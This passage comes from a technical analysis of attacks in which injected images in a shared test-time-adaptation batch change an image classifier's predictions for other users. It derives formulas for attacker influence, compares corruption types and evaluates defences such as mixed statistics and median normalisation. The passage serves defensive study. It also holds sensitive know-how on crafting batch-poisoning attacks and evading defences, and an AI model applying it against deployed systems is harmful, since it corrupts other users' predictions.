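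Accuracy before adaptation could still explain the difference in attack success between contrast and JPEG compression, since it is 13 points lower for contrast. But the 2023 attack also succeeded 44 points more often on contrast than on pixelation (interval 20 to 63), even though accuracy on those two types differs by no more than half a point both before and after adaptation. Because this second pair was found by searching all 15 types, the size of its gap may be partly luck, but the 2026 attack produced a gap in the same direction with both triggers.

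Contrast and Gaussian noise are harder for the explanation to account for, at least in the 2023 study. Accuracy under TENT is 12 points higher on contrast, so attacks should succeed clearly less often there, but the 2023 rates differed by a single trial. Under conjugate pseudo-labels, the success rate was 28 points higher on contrast (interval 2 to 50). In the 2026 study, both rates were 100% with the wave trigger and TENT, too high to reveal a difference. With the patch trigger, attacks succeeded less often on contrast (94.6%) than on noise (99.0%), as the explanation predicts.

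The same test is less exact on CIFAR-10-C, because the available accuracies come from a different network and only from severity 5. Accuracy was 14 points higher on contrast than on Gaussian noise. Attack success was also higher on contrast in Nguyen and Nguyen's results with TENT, which average over all severities. The gap was about eight points with either trigger.

### How much initial errors can explain

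Part of the link between accuracy and attack success could come from images that the model had misclassified before the attack. Wu and colleagues counted every trial, including those on such images, which may be easier to push to another wrong label.

A simple calculation limits how much this can matter. Let a be benign accuracy, r the attack success rate on images the model had right, and w the rate on images it had wrong. The overall success rate is

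a·r + (1 − a)·w.

If two corruptions differ only in accuracy, with r and w the same for both, their success rates differ by (a₁ − a₂)(w − r). Since w − r cannot exceed 1, the gap in attack success cannot exceed the gap in accuracy. Under TENT, brightness and contrast are 5 points apart in accuracy, but 48 points apart in the 2023 success rate. Brightness and Gaussian noise are 17 points apart in accuracy and 44 in success rate. Most of each gap in success rate must therefore come from differences in r or w. Less confident predictions could cause these differences, as could malicious images having a greater effect on the batch.

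### Which images the 2026 success rates count

Initial errors may not affect the 2026 figures at all. The differing totals behind the ImageNet-C percentages suggest that Nguyen and Nguyen counted only the victims that the model classified correctly without an attack. This is a reconstruction from rounded percentages, but three checks support it.

The TENT percentages imply a plausible total for 11 of the 15 types, and the ranking of those totals closely follows the accuracies from Lee and colleagues, with a correlation of 0.96. The four types in the matched comparison have totals of 152 (pixelation), 148 (contrast), 142 (fog) and 136 (JPEG compression).

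Across adaptation methods, the totals also change in the same direction as accuracy. For contrast, the total is 148 under TENT and SAR, where accuracy in the borrowed figures is 67.1%, and 155 under EATA, where it is 68.2%. If the totals counted a fixed list of victims regardless of the model's predictions, they would be the same under every method.

The results for the two older attacks that Nguyen and Nguyen reran for comparison also support this. Of the 20 ImageNet-C success rates they report for these attacks, 19 fit the totals for Gaussian noise under the corresponding adaptation methods. Under TENT, for example, the wave-trigger rates of 49.50% and 92.08% are 50 and 93 out of 101. This suggests that the comparison figures come from Gaussian noise alone, although they appear next to averages over all 15 corruption types for the new attack. It also suggests that the choice of images to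 count does not depend on the attack.

The totals for brightness and Gaussian noise fit less well. If the study marked equally many victims for each corruption, the totals should be proportional to accuracy. But the total for brightness is 1.67 times the total for Gaussian noise, while the accuracy is only 1.32 times as high. The trigger itself might cause additional errors on noisy pictures, or the accuracies, which come from another source, might have been measured on a different network.

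If the reconstruction is right, contrast is a clear exception to the accuracy explanation. The model classified more of the marked victims correctly under contrast than under JPEG compression, yet the attacker then changed a larger share of them. With the wave trigger and TENT, the attack succeeded on all 148 low-contrast images and on 127 of 136 JPEG-compressed ones, a gap of 7 points (interval 3 to 12). With the patch trigger, it succeeded on 140 of 148 and 113 of 136, a gap of 12 points (4 to 19). Initial errors cannot explain these gaps because the counts include only images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

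The low-contrast images could still have smaller leads than the JPEG-compressed ones, despite the similar accuracy. Less confident predictions could then still be easier to change, and accuracy would just be a poor measure of confidence. The published success rates cannot distinguish this explanation from a stronger effect of the malicious images.

### Matching corruptions on accuracy before attacking

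A direct test of the explanation would be to adjust each corruption until the adapted model is equally accurate on all of them, and then attack the model. Neither attack study did this. The benchmark's five levels are too coarse for such a test, but the contrast factor, noise level, JPEG quality and brightness constant can all be set to values in between.

To equalize accuracy across corruptions on ImageNet-C, it would be easier to weaken the other corruptions than to strengthen brightness, since accuracy on brightened images is 67% under TENT even at severity 5. Equal accuracy of 72%, the level for brightness at severity 3, would require milder noise, lighter compression and a contrast factor above 0.2.

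The victims should be photographs that the model classifies correctly under every corruption in the comparison, so that all the success rates are measured on the same pictures. The attacker should have the same number of malicious images, the same budget and the same target labels for each corruption. If the two groups being compared are independent, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 80% and 90% requires about 200 victims per corruption. The 2023 study on ImageNet-C used 25.

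If success rates became equal once accuracy was equal, differences in corruption strength would explain the original gaps. If contrast stayed ahead, recording each victim's lead before and after the attack would separate the remaining possibilities. Smaller starting leads on low-contrast images would point to a difference in confidence not measured by accuracy. If the leads started equal but fell further on low-contrast images, the cause would be how the malicious images affect the rest of the batch.

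## How one image in a batch changes the prediction for another

A shared-batch attack changes the batch mean and standard deviation that the network uses to normalise the victim's image, without changing the image itself. How much each image contributes to these statistics shows which properties of a corrupted batch could make it easier to attack.

### The effect on a single feature

Suppose each of n images has one value of some feature. (In a real network the average also runs over all positions in each image, but each image still has a weight of 1/n.) The victim's value is hᵢ, which is normalised to zᵢ, and an attack image's value is hⱼ, which is normalised to zⱼ.

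If the attacker raises hⱼ by a small amount Δ, the batch mean rises by Δ/n. The standard deviation σ changes by zⱼΔ/n, so it grows if the attack image was already above the mean and shrinks if it was below. Together, these change the victim's normalised value by about

−(Δ / nσ) · (1 + zᵢzⱼ).

The 1 comes from the mean, and the product zᵢzⱼ comes from the standard deviation. Wu and colleagues derive the same link but print a minus sign before the product, although differentiation gives a plus. For the batch of 2, 2, 6 and 6, the formula with a plus predicts that raising the fourth value to 6.1 lowers the third image's normalised value by 0.025. The exact decrease is 0.0248, whereas the formula with a minus predicts no change.

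In the attack Nguyen and Nguyen describe, the attacker starts from the victim's error relative to the label the attacker wants. The attacker then works backwards through the victim's normalised features, the batch mean and variance, and the features of the attack images to the pixels of those images. This gives the direction in which to change each pixel.

### The attacker's share and the spread of the other images

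Larger changes need a different formula. Let the attacker control a share α of the batch, and let all the attack images have a feature value d standard deviations above the mean of the benign images. A victim that would have had the normalised value z₀ among the benign images alone now gets

z = (z₀ − αd) / √((1 − α)(1 + αd²)).

With z₀ = 1 and d = 3, the result is 0.85 if the attacker controls 5 of the 200 images, 0.54 if they control 20, and −0.30 if they control 100.

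The unit of d is the standard deviation of the benign images' values. Halving that standard deviation doubles d if the attack images stay at the same raw distance from the benign ones. For an attacker with 20 images, raising d from 1.5 to 3 lowers the victim's value from 0.81 to 0.54. A corruption that brings benign features closer together would therefore help the attacker, unless it also reduced the distance that the attack images can reach.

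Extreme values have a limited effect because they also increase the standard deviation. As d grows, every benign image's normalized value approaches −√(α/(1 − α)), or −0.33 for a 10% share. This removes the differences between benign images on that feature but does not by itself produce the label the attacker wants, so a targeted attack has to coordinate changes across many features.

The attack's success rate rises steeply as the attacker controls more of the batch. On CIFAR-10-C with batch statistics alone, Wu and colleagues' attack succeeded in 26% of trials when the attacker controlled 10 of the 200 images, 55% with 20 and 93% with 40. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, ran the same kind of attack at severity 5 and found success rates of 22%, 42% and 84%.

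The formula also implies that the share of attack images in a batch matters more than their number. Wu and colleagues kept the share at 10% and varied the batch size from 10 to 200. The attack success rate stayed between 55% and 61% on CIFAR-10-C and at or near 100% on ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-100-C, however, it rose from 75% in the smallest batches to 94% in the largest, which the formula does not explain.

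### Batch statistics or parameter updates

Methods such as TENT also use the batch to update the model's parameters, so attack images may change other predictions through that update as well as through the batch statistics. Wu and colleagues tested how much an attacker gains by anticipating the update. With five attack images on ImageNet-C, this attack succeeded 74.9% of the time under TENT, compared with 75.7% for a simpler attack that uses only batch statistics. Under conjugate pseudo-labels, the rates were 59.4% and 57.9%, respectively.

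The 2023 attack succeeds less often under methods that update parameters, possibly because the updates make predictions more confident, and so harder to change, even when they reduce accuracy. When Wu and colleagues made the updates five times as large, success fell from 76% to 52% under TENT and from 58% to 32% under conjugate pseudo-labels, although benign accuracy also fell by about four points on average. Higher accuracy alone therefore does not explain the attack's lower success. The attacker's failure to anticipate the update cannot be the main reason either, since anticipating it hardly helped.

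Su and colleagues argue that attacks fitted to the benign images in the same batch make adaptation look riskier than it is, because they exploit that batch's statistics instead of the parameter updates. If so, the 2023 success rates mostly reflect one way of normalising features, and may have little bearing on adaptation methods that do not use it.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) found that their attack succeeded only about 13% of the time on CIFAR-10-C against CoTTA, which averages the model's parameters over time. Blurring, cropping or flipping the attack images raised this to about 41%. Batch statistics alone do not explain the 13% rate, because averaging parameters does not in itself stop images in a batch from affecting each other through those statistics. Either parameter updates matter to this attack or some other part of CoTTA protects the victim.

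### Mixing in training statistics

If attacks work through batch statistics, reducing the weight of those statistics should reduce success. Wu and colleagues replaced the batch mean μ and variance σ² with mixtures

μ̄ = τμₛ + (1 − τ)μ and σ̄² = τσₛ² + (1 − τ)σ²,

where μₛ and σₛ² come from the training data and τ is a weight between 0 and 1. An attack image can change only the batch terms, so its influence on the victim becomes

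−((1 − τ)Δ / nσ̄) · (1 + (hᵢ − μ̄)(hⱼ − μ) / σ̄²).

At τ = 1 the influence is zero, so attacks cannot work this way. But the model also loses the benefit of batch statistics. On ImageNet-C at severity 3, an ordinary ResNet's benign accuracy falls from 52.2% to 39.8%.

At τ = 0.6, accuracy was 53.3%, slightly higher than with batch statistics alone. If the training and batch statistics are similar, each attack image has about 40% of its former influence, so 20 images should have about as much influence as eight did without the defence. Without it, attacks succeeded 81% of the time with five images and 99.5% with ten, so the success rate with 20 should remain high under the defence. Wu and colleagues' approximate figures are consistent with this, since they imply that mixing alone lowered success by roughly 10 percentage points at most.

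By the same reasoning, 40 images on CIFAR-10-C should have the effect of about 16, which would put success below 55%. Wu and colleagues report a smaller fall, of about 30 points from near 100%. An attacker allowed to use any pixel values can partly make up for weaker influence by making larger changes.

Wu and colleagues also tried two adversarially trained models, whose training included attacked images. With 20 attack images on ImageNet-C, success was 53% and 44%, compared with 100% on the ordinary model. Mixing at τ = 0.6 lowered success to about 20%. Robust training is a less specific test of the mechanism because it could make the attack images' features respond less to pixel changes, or make the victim's prediction less sensitive to a given shift in the statistics. Its protection is also limited when attack images make up a larger share of the batch. With 40 attack images and no mixing,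 success was 93% and 78%.

### The largest shifts come late in the network

Wu and colleagues compared the batch statistics with and without an attack in all 53 batch normalisation layers of a ResNet. They measured how far the values in one histogram of the statistics would have to move to match the other, relative to the range of the benign values. This distance stayed low through most of the network and jumped in the last few layers, most of all in layer 52. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10-C with Gaussian noise, where the attack images' features resembled those of benign images in the early layers and differed more in the deeper ones.

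To test whether the late shifts matter, Wu and colleagues kept τ = 0.6 and used only training statistics in the last layers. With 20 attack images, doing this in the last eight layers lowered success on the ordinary model by about 40 points. The effect on benign accuracy was small until the change covered many layers:

| Statistics used, ImageNet-C | Ordinary model | Two robust models |
|---|---|---|
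| Training only | 39.8% | 30.7%, 31.0% |
| Batch only | 52.2% | 53.5%, 53.1% |
| Mixed, τ = 0.6 | 53.3% | 52.9%, 52.5% |
| Mixed, training only in last 8 layers | 52.5% | 52.4%, 52.1% |
| Mixed, training only in last 16 layers | 51.2% | 52.0%, 51.4% |
| Mixed, training only in last 32 layers | 46.2% | 48.4%, 48.2% |

Much, but not all, of the attack therefore works through the late layers. With 40 attack images, using both mixing and training statistics in the last 16 layers lowered the success rate by only about 20 percentage points on the ordinary model, but by about 70 on the robust ones.

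These results make it harder to explain attack success from pixels alone. A corruption may reduce the spread of a feature in the first layer, but each batch normalisation layer rescales its features, so the spread in layer 52 depends on all the layers in between. To know whether one corruption leaves benign features closer together than another, researchers would have to measure the features' standard deviations in each layer under each corruption. None of the three studies by Wu, Nguyen and Park and their co-authors reports these measurements.

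Networks with more normalisation layers are not consistently more vulnerable. With 40 attack images on CIFAR-10-C, attacks succeeded 93% of the time on a ResNet with 28 such layers and 79% of the time on a VGG network with 16. With ten attack images, the success rate was 26% on the ResNet and 42% on the VGG network.

### Replacing the mean with a median

Park and colleagues' defence, MedBN, subtracts the batch's median instead of its mean. A single extreme value can move the mean by any amount, but it can move the median only within the range of the other values. MedBN still measures spread by the mean squared distance from the median, so extreme values can still affect the division.

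If five images in a batch have the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, replacing the 5 with 50 changes the normalised value of the image at 4 from 0.71 to −0.42 when normalisation uses the mean. With the median, that value stays positive but shrinks to 0.05, because the spread grows about fifteenfold.

In Park and colleagues' tests, the attacker knew about the defence and controlled 40 of 200 images on the CIFAR datasets and 20 on ImageNet-C. Using medians instead of ordinary batch statistics lowered the attack success rate from 84% to 19% on CIFAR-10-C, from 92% to 3% on CIFAR-100-C and from 98% to 0.4% on ImageNet-C. Benign accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on the CIFAR datasets and about three on ImageNet-C.

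A stricter version also replaced the measure of spread with a median. On CIFAR-10-C, this lowered the attack's success rate from 19% to 3%, close to the roughly 2% that ordinary errors would produce if they fell evenly across the wrong labels. Much of the attack's remaining success under the first version therefore seems to have come through the measure of spread. But the stricter version raised the error rate on ImageNet-C from 70% to 85%, which makes it impractical there.

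Nguyen and Nguyen's attack, by contrast, still succeeded about 80% of the time on CIFAR-10-C against median statistics, down from 92% with the wave trigger and 84% with the patch. They attribute this to how the attacker calculates the changes. A small change to a single value usually doesn't move the median, so an attacker who works through the median learns little about which pixels to change. Their attacker instead works on a copy of the model with ordinary batch normalisation, and the resulting images also shift the median. If they are right, Park and colleagues' low success rates partly reflect a poorly guided attack.

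Another possible explanation is the attacker's share of the batch. Park and colleagues prove that the median's shift has a limit only if the attacker controls less than half of it, while Nguyen and Nguyen's attacker controls exactly half. If benign and attack values follow normal distributions with equal spread and centres three standard deviations apart, a 20% share moves the mean by 0.6 standard deviations and the median by 0.32. A 50% share moves both by 1.5, so the median gives no protection against this shift. In Park and colleagues' tests, success against the median rose from 7% with 10 attack images to 38% with 80. Running the 2026 attack with a 20% share against medians would help distinguish between the two explanations.

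### Defences measured by corruption type

Park and colleagues report attack success at severity 5 for each corruption type, with and without defences, including their version of Wu and colleagues' mixing defence.

| Dataset and statistics | Brightness | JPEG compression | Gaussian noise | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, batch | 73% | 78% | 82% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10-C, mixed | 22% | 34% | 44% | 36% |
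| CIFAR-10-C, median | 12% | 26% | 26% | 17% |
| CIFAR-100-C, batch | 94% | 83% | 96% | 98% |
| CIFAR-100-C, mixed | 10% | 18% | 15% | 24% |
| CIFAR-100-C, median | 4% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| ImageNet-C, batch | 99% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet-C, mixed | 27% | 24% | 24% | 57% |
| ImageNet-C, median | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Even without a defence, CIFAR-10-C is the only dataset where brightness is the hardest type of corruption to attack. On CIFAR-100-C, the attack success rate is 94% for brightness but 77% for defocus blur. On ImageNet-C, attacks succeed so often on every type that the ranking means little.

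On CIFAR-10-C, using medians moves contrast from second to joint eighth among the 15 corruption types by attack success rate. This fits the idea that attacks often succeed on contrast because the attack images shift the batch mean. With medians, attacks succeed more often on Gaussian noise and JPEG compression than on contrast, and noise also causes more ordinary errors than contrast on this dataset at severity 5. But on ImageNet-C, contrast has the highest success rate of all 15 types under the mixing defence. TENT's benign accuracy on that dataset is also lowest on severity 5 contrast, so either a weakened victim model or a stronger shift in the batch statistics could explain this result.

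These percentages are consistent with three runs over 50 batches on each CIFAR dataset and 25 on ImageNet-C. If the repeated runs add no new information, the 95% interval is 3 to 52 points for the 31-point gap between contrast and brightness under mixing on ImageNet-C, and −2 to 29 points for the 14-point gap between JPEG compression and brightness under medians on CIFAR-10-C. Wu and colleagues report results for their own defences only as averages over corruption types.

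### Models without batch normalisation

In a network that normalises each image separately, one image cannot affect the prediction for another through batch statistics. Wu and colleagues tested such a network, a ResNet with group normalisation, which computes means and variances over groups of features within a single image. The model adapted by learning to predict how far an image had been rotated, and the attacker inserted upside-down images to disrupt this learning. With 40 of them in a batch of 200, the error rate on other users' images from CIFAR-10-C rose from 14.5% to 25.4%.

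Parameter updates alone can therefore harm other users' predictions. But this attack was designed to cause errors in general rather than a chosen label, and Wu and colleagues report only averages over corruption types. Neither Nguyen and Nguyen nor Park and colleagues report success rates by corruption type for a model without batch normalisation. These studies therefore don't test whether brightness would still be the hardest corruption to attack on such a model, and contrast among the easiest.

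## Contrast and brightness: shrinking differences between pixels against shifting them

On ImageNet-C at severity 3, a model adapting with TENT correctly classifies 67% of low-contrast pictures and 72% of brightened ones, yet attacks succeed far more often on the low-contrast ones. A possible reason is that the contrast corruption multiplies the differences between a picture's pixels by a factor c below 1, while the brightness corruption mostly adds the same amount to every pixel and leaves the differences unchanged. Classifiers rely heavily on differences between pixels, such as edges, so shrinking these differences could leave less for an attacker to overcome.

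### A fixed budget on a fainter picture

Suppose a classifier tells two classes apart by checking whether the left of two pixels is lighter than the right. If the pixels are at 0.8 and 0.2, an attacker needs a budget of 0.3 per pixel to make them equal. Lowering the contrast with c = 0.2 moves them to 0.56 and 0.44, so a budget of 0.06 is enough. Adding 0.1 of brightness instead moves them to 0.9 and 0.3, and the attacker still needs 0.3.

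The same holds for a whole picture. If C is the contrast corruption and the attacker's changes δ average to zero in each colour channel, then

C(x) + δ = C(x + δ/c).

Adding δ to a low-contrast picture therefore gives the same result as adding δ/c to the original and then lowering the contrast. If batch normalisation rescales the features to their usual spread, the later layers receive the same input as they would from x + δ/c. At c = 0.2, the ImageNet setting for severity 3, a change of 16/255 (the budget in Nguyen and Nguyen's study) then has the same effect as a change of 80/255 to the original. At c = 0.4, the CIFAR setting, it has the same effect as a change of 40/255.

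The rescaling is not always complete, because lowering contrast shrinks the differences within a picture but not the differences in average colour between pictures. For example, a feature that responds to both might have a standard deviation of 1 from patterns within pictures and 0.5 from average colour, for a total of √1.25, or 1.12. With c = 0.2, the total falls to √(0.04 + 0.25), or 0.54, so normalisation makes a given change count about twice as much as before, rather than the five times that complete rescaling would give. But the picture's own pattern is also left at only 42% of its usual strength, so the change is still five times as strong relative to the pattern as it was before.

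Direct attacks provide some evidence for this argument. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a picture's contrast helps determine how large a change must be before a person sees a different object. In its examples from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, large changes altered what low-contrast pictures appeared to show, while high-contrast pictures remained recognizable under the same limits on the size of the change. This is a hypothesis supported by examples, and the pictures differed naturally in contrast rather than being corrupted versions of the same photographs.

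Researchers could test the argument on adapting models by shrinking the budget along with the contrast. If only the ratio of budget to contrast matters, a budget of 6.4/255 at c = 0.4 should work about as well as 16/255 on uncorrupted pictures. Nguyen and Nguyen tried budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 and found that success rose with the budget under all five adaptation methods, but they don't break these results down by corruption.

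### When the attacker has no budget

This argument cannot explain the contrast result in Wu and colleagues' main tests, where the attacker could use any valid pixel values. But that freedom gives the attacker a different advantage, because their images can use the full range from black to white even when everyone else's are faint. The attacker's images then have a disproportionate effect on the batch's standard deviation.

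Take a feature with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary pictures. In a batch of low-contrast pictures with c = 0.2, its standard deviation is 0.2 and its variance 0.04. Now let the attacker supply 10% of the batch at full contrast, with a variance of 1 and the same mean. The batch variance becomes

0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.136,

which gives a standard deviation of 0.37. Batch normalisation divides every image's feature by this number, so the benign features end up with a standard deviation of 0.2/0.37, or 54% of their proper spread. Without the attacker they would have had all of it. In a batch of ordinary pictures, the same attack images would not reduce the spread at all.

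When the attacker's share is α, the remaining spread is c/√((1 − α)c² + α). The table gives this value for three of the benchmark's settings.

| Attacker's share of the batch | c = 0.4 (CIFAR, severity 3) | c = 0.2 (ImageNet, severity 3) | c = 0.05 (ImageNet, severity 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 94% | 79% | 30% |
| 5% | 89% | 67% | 22% |
| 10% | 81% | 54% | 16% |
| 20% | 70% | 42% | 11% |

Low contrast squeezes the benign features together, which is not enough for a targeted attack, but it also makes the batch means easier to shift. If the attack images all have a feature value one ordinary standard deviation above the mean, they are five benign standard deviations above it at c = 0.2. If they make up 10% of the batch, a victim's normalised value then falls from 1 to 0.28 by the formula, compared with 0.90 at ordinary contrast. With 5 attack images out of 200, it falls to 0.70 at low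 contrast and 0.98 at ordinary contrast.

The 2023 results allow only a rough check of the calculation. Wu and colleagues' attacker controlled 2.5% of the batch on ImageNet-C and 10% on the CIFAR datasets, so the table gives similar remaining spreads, 79% and 81%. The measured gap between contrast and brightness was 48 points on ImageNet-C and 24 on CIFAR-10-C. The intervals for these gaps overlap, and the networks and images also differed, so the comparison neither supports nor refutes the calculation.

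The same reasoning may explain why mixing in training statistics protected low-contrast pictures so poorly in Park and colleagues' tests at severity 5. Training statistics come from pictures with ordinary contrast, so if they have a weight of 0.6 in the variance, the standard deviation used for normalisation cannot fall below √0.6, or about 0.77. With c = 0.05, benign features then keep only about 6% of their proper spread even before an attack. If the attacker controls 10% of the batch, as in those tests, and the attack images are one ordinary standard deviation from the mean, they shift every normalised value by about 0.05, which is almost the entire benign spread of 0.06.

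### Why most of a brightness shift cancels

If a brightness change adds the same amount to neighbouring pixels, an edge detector responds as before. A feature that responds to lightness itself shifts by about the same amount in every picture, so subtracting the batch mean cancels most of the shift.

The subtraction is less exact when the attacker's images are not brightened. At severity 3 on ImageNet, the corruption adds 0.3 to a grey pixel. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, this is a shift of 1.2 standard deviations. With 10% of the batch left at ordinary brightness, the batch variance rises from 1 to

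1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 1.2² = 1.13.

The benign features keep 94% of their proper spread, compared with 54% in the contrast example, and are about 0.11 too high after normalisation. An attacker can still change these features by altering the attack images, but the brightness corruption itself helps little.

Real brightening keeps hue and saturation fixed, so it does not shift all color channels equally. In the earlier example of a reddish pixel, the gap between red and green grows from 0.3 to 0.4. This makes a fixed budget smaller relative to the gap, while reducing contrast has the opposite effect. But brightening also removes detail from light areas. With b = 0.3, every pixel with a value above 0.7 ends up at 1, so light grey sky at 0.75 and a cloud at 0.95 become identical. The balance between these effects depends on the picture, and neither attack study measured it.

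### Clipping and trigger visibility

Two other effects might widen the gap between contrast and brightness, though neither attack study tested them.

Clipping leaves an attacker less room on a bright picture. A pixel that is already white can only get darker, so any part of the attack that would have made it lighter is lost. In a linear model, an attack that would lighten as many pixels as it darkens loses about 20% of its effect if 40% of the values are already at white. This cannot matter in Wu and colleagues' main tests, where the attacker could replace the pixel values entirely. It could matter in Nguyen and Nguyen's study if the attacker's own pictures were brightened before the attack.

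Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, tested a similar idea on direct attacks and rejected it. They pushed the pixel values of CIFAR-10 pictures to 0 or 1, so that an attacker could move each value in only one direction, and trained networks to resist attacks on these pictures. Accuracy under attack was 79.7%. It was 79.4% when they let the attack go beyond the valid range, which doubled the range over which it could change each value. On unaltered pictures, accuracy under attack was 43.2% with the limits and 43.0% without. The largest drop they list was from 98.1% to 96.1%, on black-and-white handwritten digits.

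Those networks had trained on the same kind of pictures and against attacks that stayed within the limits, so an ordinary network might respond differently to clipping. But the effect is so small that clipping probably doesn't explain much of the attacks' low success on brightened pictures.

The other possibility is that Nguyen and Nguyen's wave trigger stands out more on a low-contrast picture. The wave has an amplitude of 16/255 and a standard deviation of about 11/255. In a picture whose pixels have a standard deviation of 64/255, the wave is 18% as strong as the picture. If the contrast is lowered to c = 0.2 before the wave is added, the picture's standard deviation falls to 13/255 and the wave is almost 90% as strong. Brightening leaves the ratio near 18%, apart from clipping. A more prominent trigger should be easier for the model to link to the attacker's label.

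If trigger visibility were the main cause, the gap between contrast and brightness should be larger with the wave than with the patch. The averages over adaptation methods don't show this consistently:

| Dataset | Contrast minus brightness, wave | Contrast minus brightness, patch |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 18 points | 20 points |
| CIFAR-100-C | 33 points | 20 points |
| ImageNet-C | 16 points | 24 points |

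Only CIFAR-100-C fits the prediction. On ImageNet-C, the success rate on contrast with the wave was already 99.7%, which left little room for a larger gap. Wu and colleagues' attack used no trigger and still succeeded more often on contrast, so trigger visibility cannot be the only cause.

A third trigger, WaNet, would better test whether visibility explains why attacks succeed more often on contrast than on brightness. WaNet bends the picture slightly instead of adding a pattern, which changes pixels only where neighbouring values differ. Lowering the contrast beforehand would therefore make the trigger fainter by the same factor as the picture. If attacks with WaNet still succeeded more often on contrast than on brightness, visibility would not be the reason. Nguyen and Nguyen also ran their attack with WaNet, but they report its success rates, which range from 81% to 100%, only by adaptation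 method and not by type of corruption.

Whether the trigger is added before or after the contrast is reduced also matters. If the trigger is a sticker on an object and the camera takes a washed-out photograph, the sticker loses contrast along with the rest of the image.

### Where the scaling argument falls short

The batch calculation assumes a purely linear network. In such a network, the 54% figure would be the same at every normalisation layer, because dividing all the features by the same number preserves the ratio between the benign spread and the attacker's. Real networks add a learned shift after normalising and then usually set negative values to 0. With a learned shift of −0.5, a normalised value of 1 becomes 0.5. If the attack first squeezes that value to 0.54, only 0.04 remains, so the response falls by 92% instead of 46%. With a positive shift, the percentage drop would be smaller.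 The effect of the squeeze in later layers therefore depends on the network and would have to be measured.

This problem affects the budget argument less. If the first normalisation layer undid the contrast change completely, the later layers would behave exactly as they would for x + δ/c, however complicated they were. But the contrast change also destroys information, because an ordinary image file rounds each colour to one of 256 levels. A picture that used all of them has about 52 left at c = 0.2 and about 13 at c = 0.05. ImageNet-C's light JPEG compression may remove more of the faint detail. Batch normalisation enlarges the rounding errors along with the picture. Low-contrast images could therefore be easy to attack partly because they are damaged, not only because the attacker's changes are relatively larger.

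The other corruptions are a more serious problem for the scaling argument. Gaussian noise at severity 3 on ImageNet increases the differences between pixels, raising a standard deviation of 0.25 to about 0.31 before clipping, which should make an attacker's changes relatively weaker. Yet against batch statistics alone, the 2023 attack succeeded almost as often on noise as on contrast. Noise must help the attacker in some other way, which could also explain part of the result on contrast.

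Blur fits the argument somewhat better because it shrinks only some differences between pixels. Averaging each pixel with its two neighbours reduces an alternating pattern of +1 and −1 to a third of its strength but leaves a gradual change from light to dark intact. Features that respond to fine detail would become weaker, much as they do under low contrast, and frosted glass blur has some of the highest attack success rates in the 2026 study. But pixelation also removes fine detail, and attacks on it succeed relatively rarely in both studies on ImageNet-C. The sharp edges that pixelation adds between its blocks might keep the features spread out, but this is a guess without measurements of the features.

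### Stronger changes in lightness

The low attack success on brightened images was measured on one kind of brightening at moderate strength. The benchmark has no darkening corruption, and its brightness settings were not chosen to mislead a classifier.

In *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2023) multiplied the pixel values of 50,000 ImageNet pictures by factors from 0.5 to 2.9 and clipped the results. They tested six fixed networks with no attacker, and the table shows the accuracy of two of them.

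| Factor | ResNet50 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80.0% | 58.3% |
| 1 (unaltered) | 85.8% | 71.6% |
| 1.5 | 80.6% | 63.5% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 48.6% |
| 2.9 | 53.9% | 28.5% |

Multiplying pixel values by 2.9 turns every value above about 0.34 into 1, so most of the detail in the lighter half of a picture disappears. This is much more damaging than the benchmark's brightness corruption, which lowers TENT's accuracy by only five points between severities 3 and 5.

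Multiplying pixel values also changes the differences between them, so it affects an attacker's budget differently from a uniform shift. Halving every value halves the differences, so a change of 16/255 to the darkened picture corresponds to 32/255 on the original. By the budget argument, darkened pictures should be easier to attack than unaltered ones, and doubling the values should make attacks harder where the values don't clip. Hu and colleagues tested neither prediction.

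An attacker can also change only a picture's lightness and leave its colour channels alone, as in *ALA* (Adversarial Lightness Attack) by Huang, Sun and colleagues (2022). The attack replaces each lightness level with another according to a curve made of 64 straight segments, and adjusts the segments' slopes until the classifier makes a mistake. With no limit on how much any pixel could change, the attack succeeded on 97.5% of the pictures with a ResNet50 and on 96% to 99% with three other networks.

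This attack changes contrast as well as brightness. A segment with a slope below 1 reduces the contrast between pixels in that range of lightness, and a slope above 1 increases it. In the full version a slope can also be negative, which reverses the order of light and dark in that range. A simpler version that kept the order succeeded 84% of the time, and allowing reversals alone raised this to 94%. When Huang and colleagues kept the order and also added limits to make the pictures look natural, success fell to 74%. Even without reversals, a curve with 64 adjustable slopes gives an attacker far more control than a single brightness setting.

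The attack can also work with real lighting. Huang and colleagues photographed 50 objects, computed a misleading lightness pattern for each and rearranged real lights to imitate it. The new photographs fooled the classifier in 80% of cases. The attack was weaker without access to the target network. Pictures made to fool the ResNet50 fooled the other three networks 29% to 44% of the time.

These attacks target fixed networks directly, so they don't contradict the low success rates on brightened batches. An attacker who can easily mislead a fixed model by choosing the lighting may still struggle to mislead an adapting model about uniformly brightened pictures. The two problems are related, though. After Huang and colleagues retrained a ResNet50 on a mixture of ordinary and attacked pictures, its accuracy on ImageNet-C's brightness corruption rose from 58.9% to 62.0%.

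### Networks trained on altered pictures

Some studies of contrast, brightness and attacks change the training pictures as well as the test pictures. Their results are not directly comparable with those of the two attack studies, whose models were trained on ordinary pictures and were given corrupted ones only after training. A network trained only on low-contrast pictures can learn to respond strongly to small differences between pixels.

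Ding and colleagues changed CIFAR-10 pictures with

x̂ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p),

which they call saturation. With p = 2 the picture stays the same. A smaller p pulls values toward mid-grey, and a larger p pushes them toward 0 or 1. For example, 0.8 becomes 0.68 with p = 1 and 0.89 with p = 4. For each setting they trained one network normally and another to resist attacks with a budget of 8/255. The last column of the table gives the share of originally correct predictions that the attack overturned, worked out from the two columns before it.

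| Setting | Normal training, no attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, under attack | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
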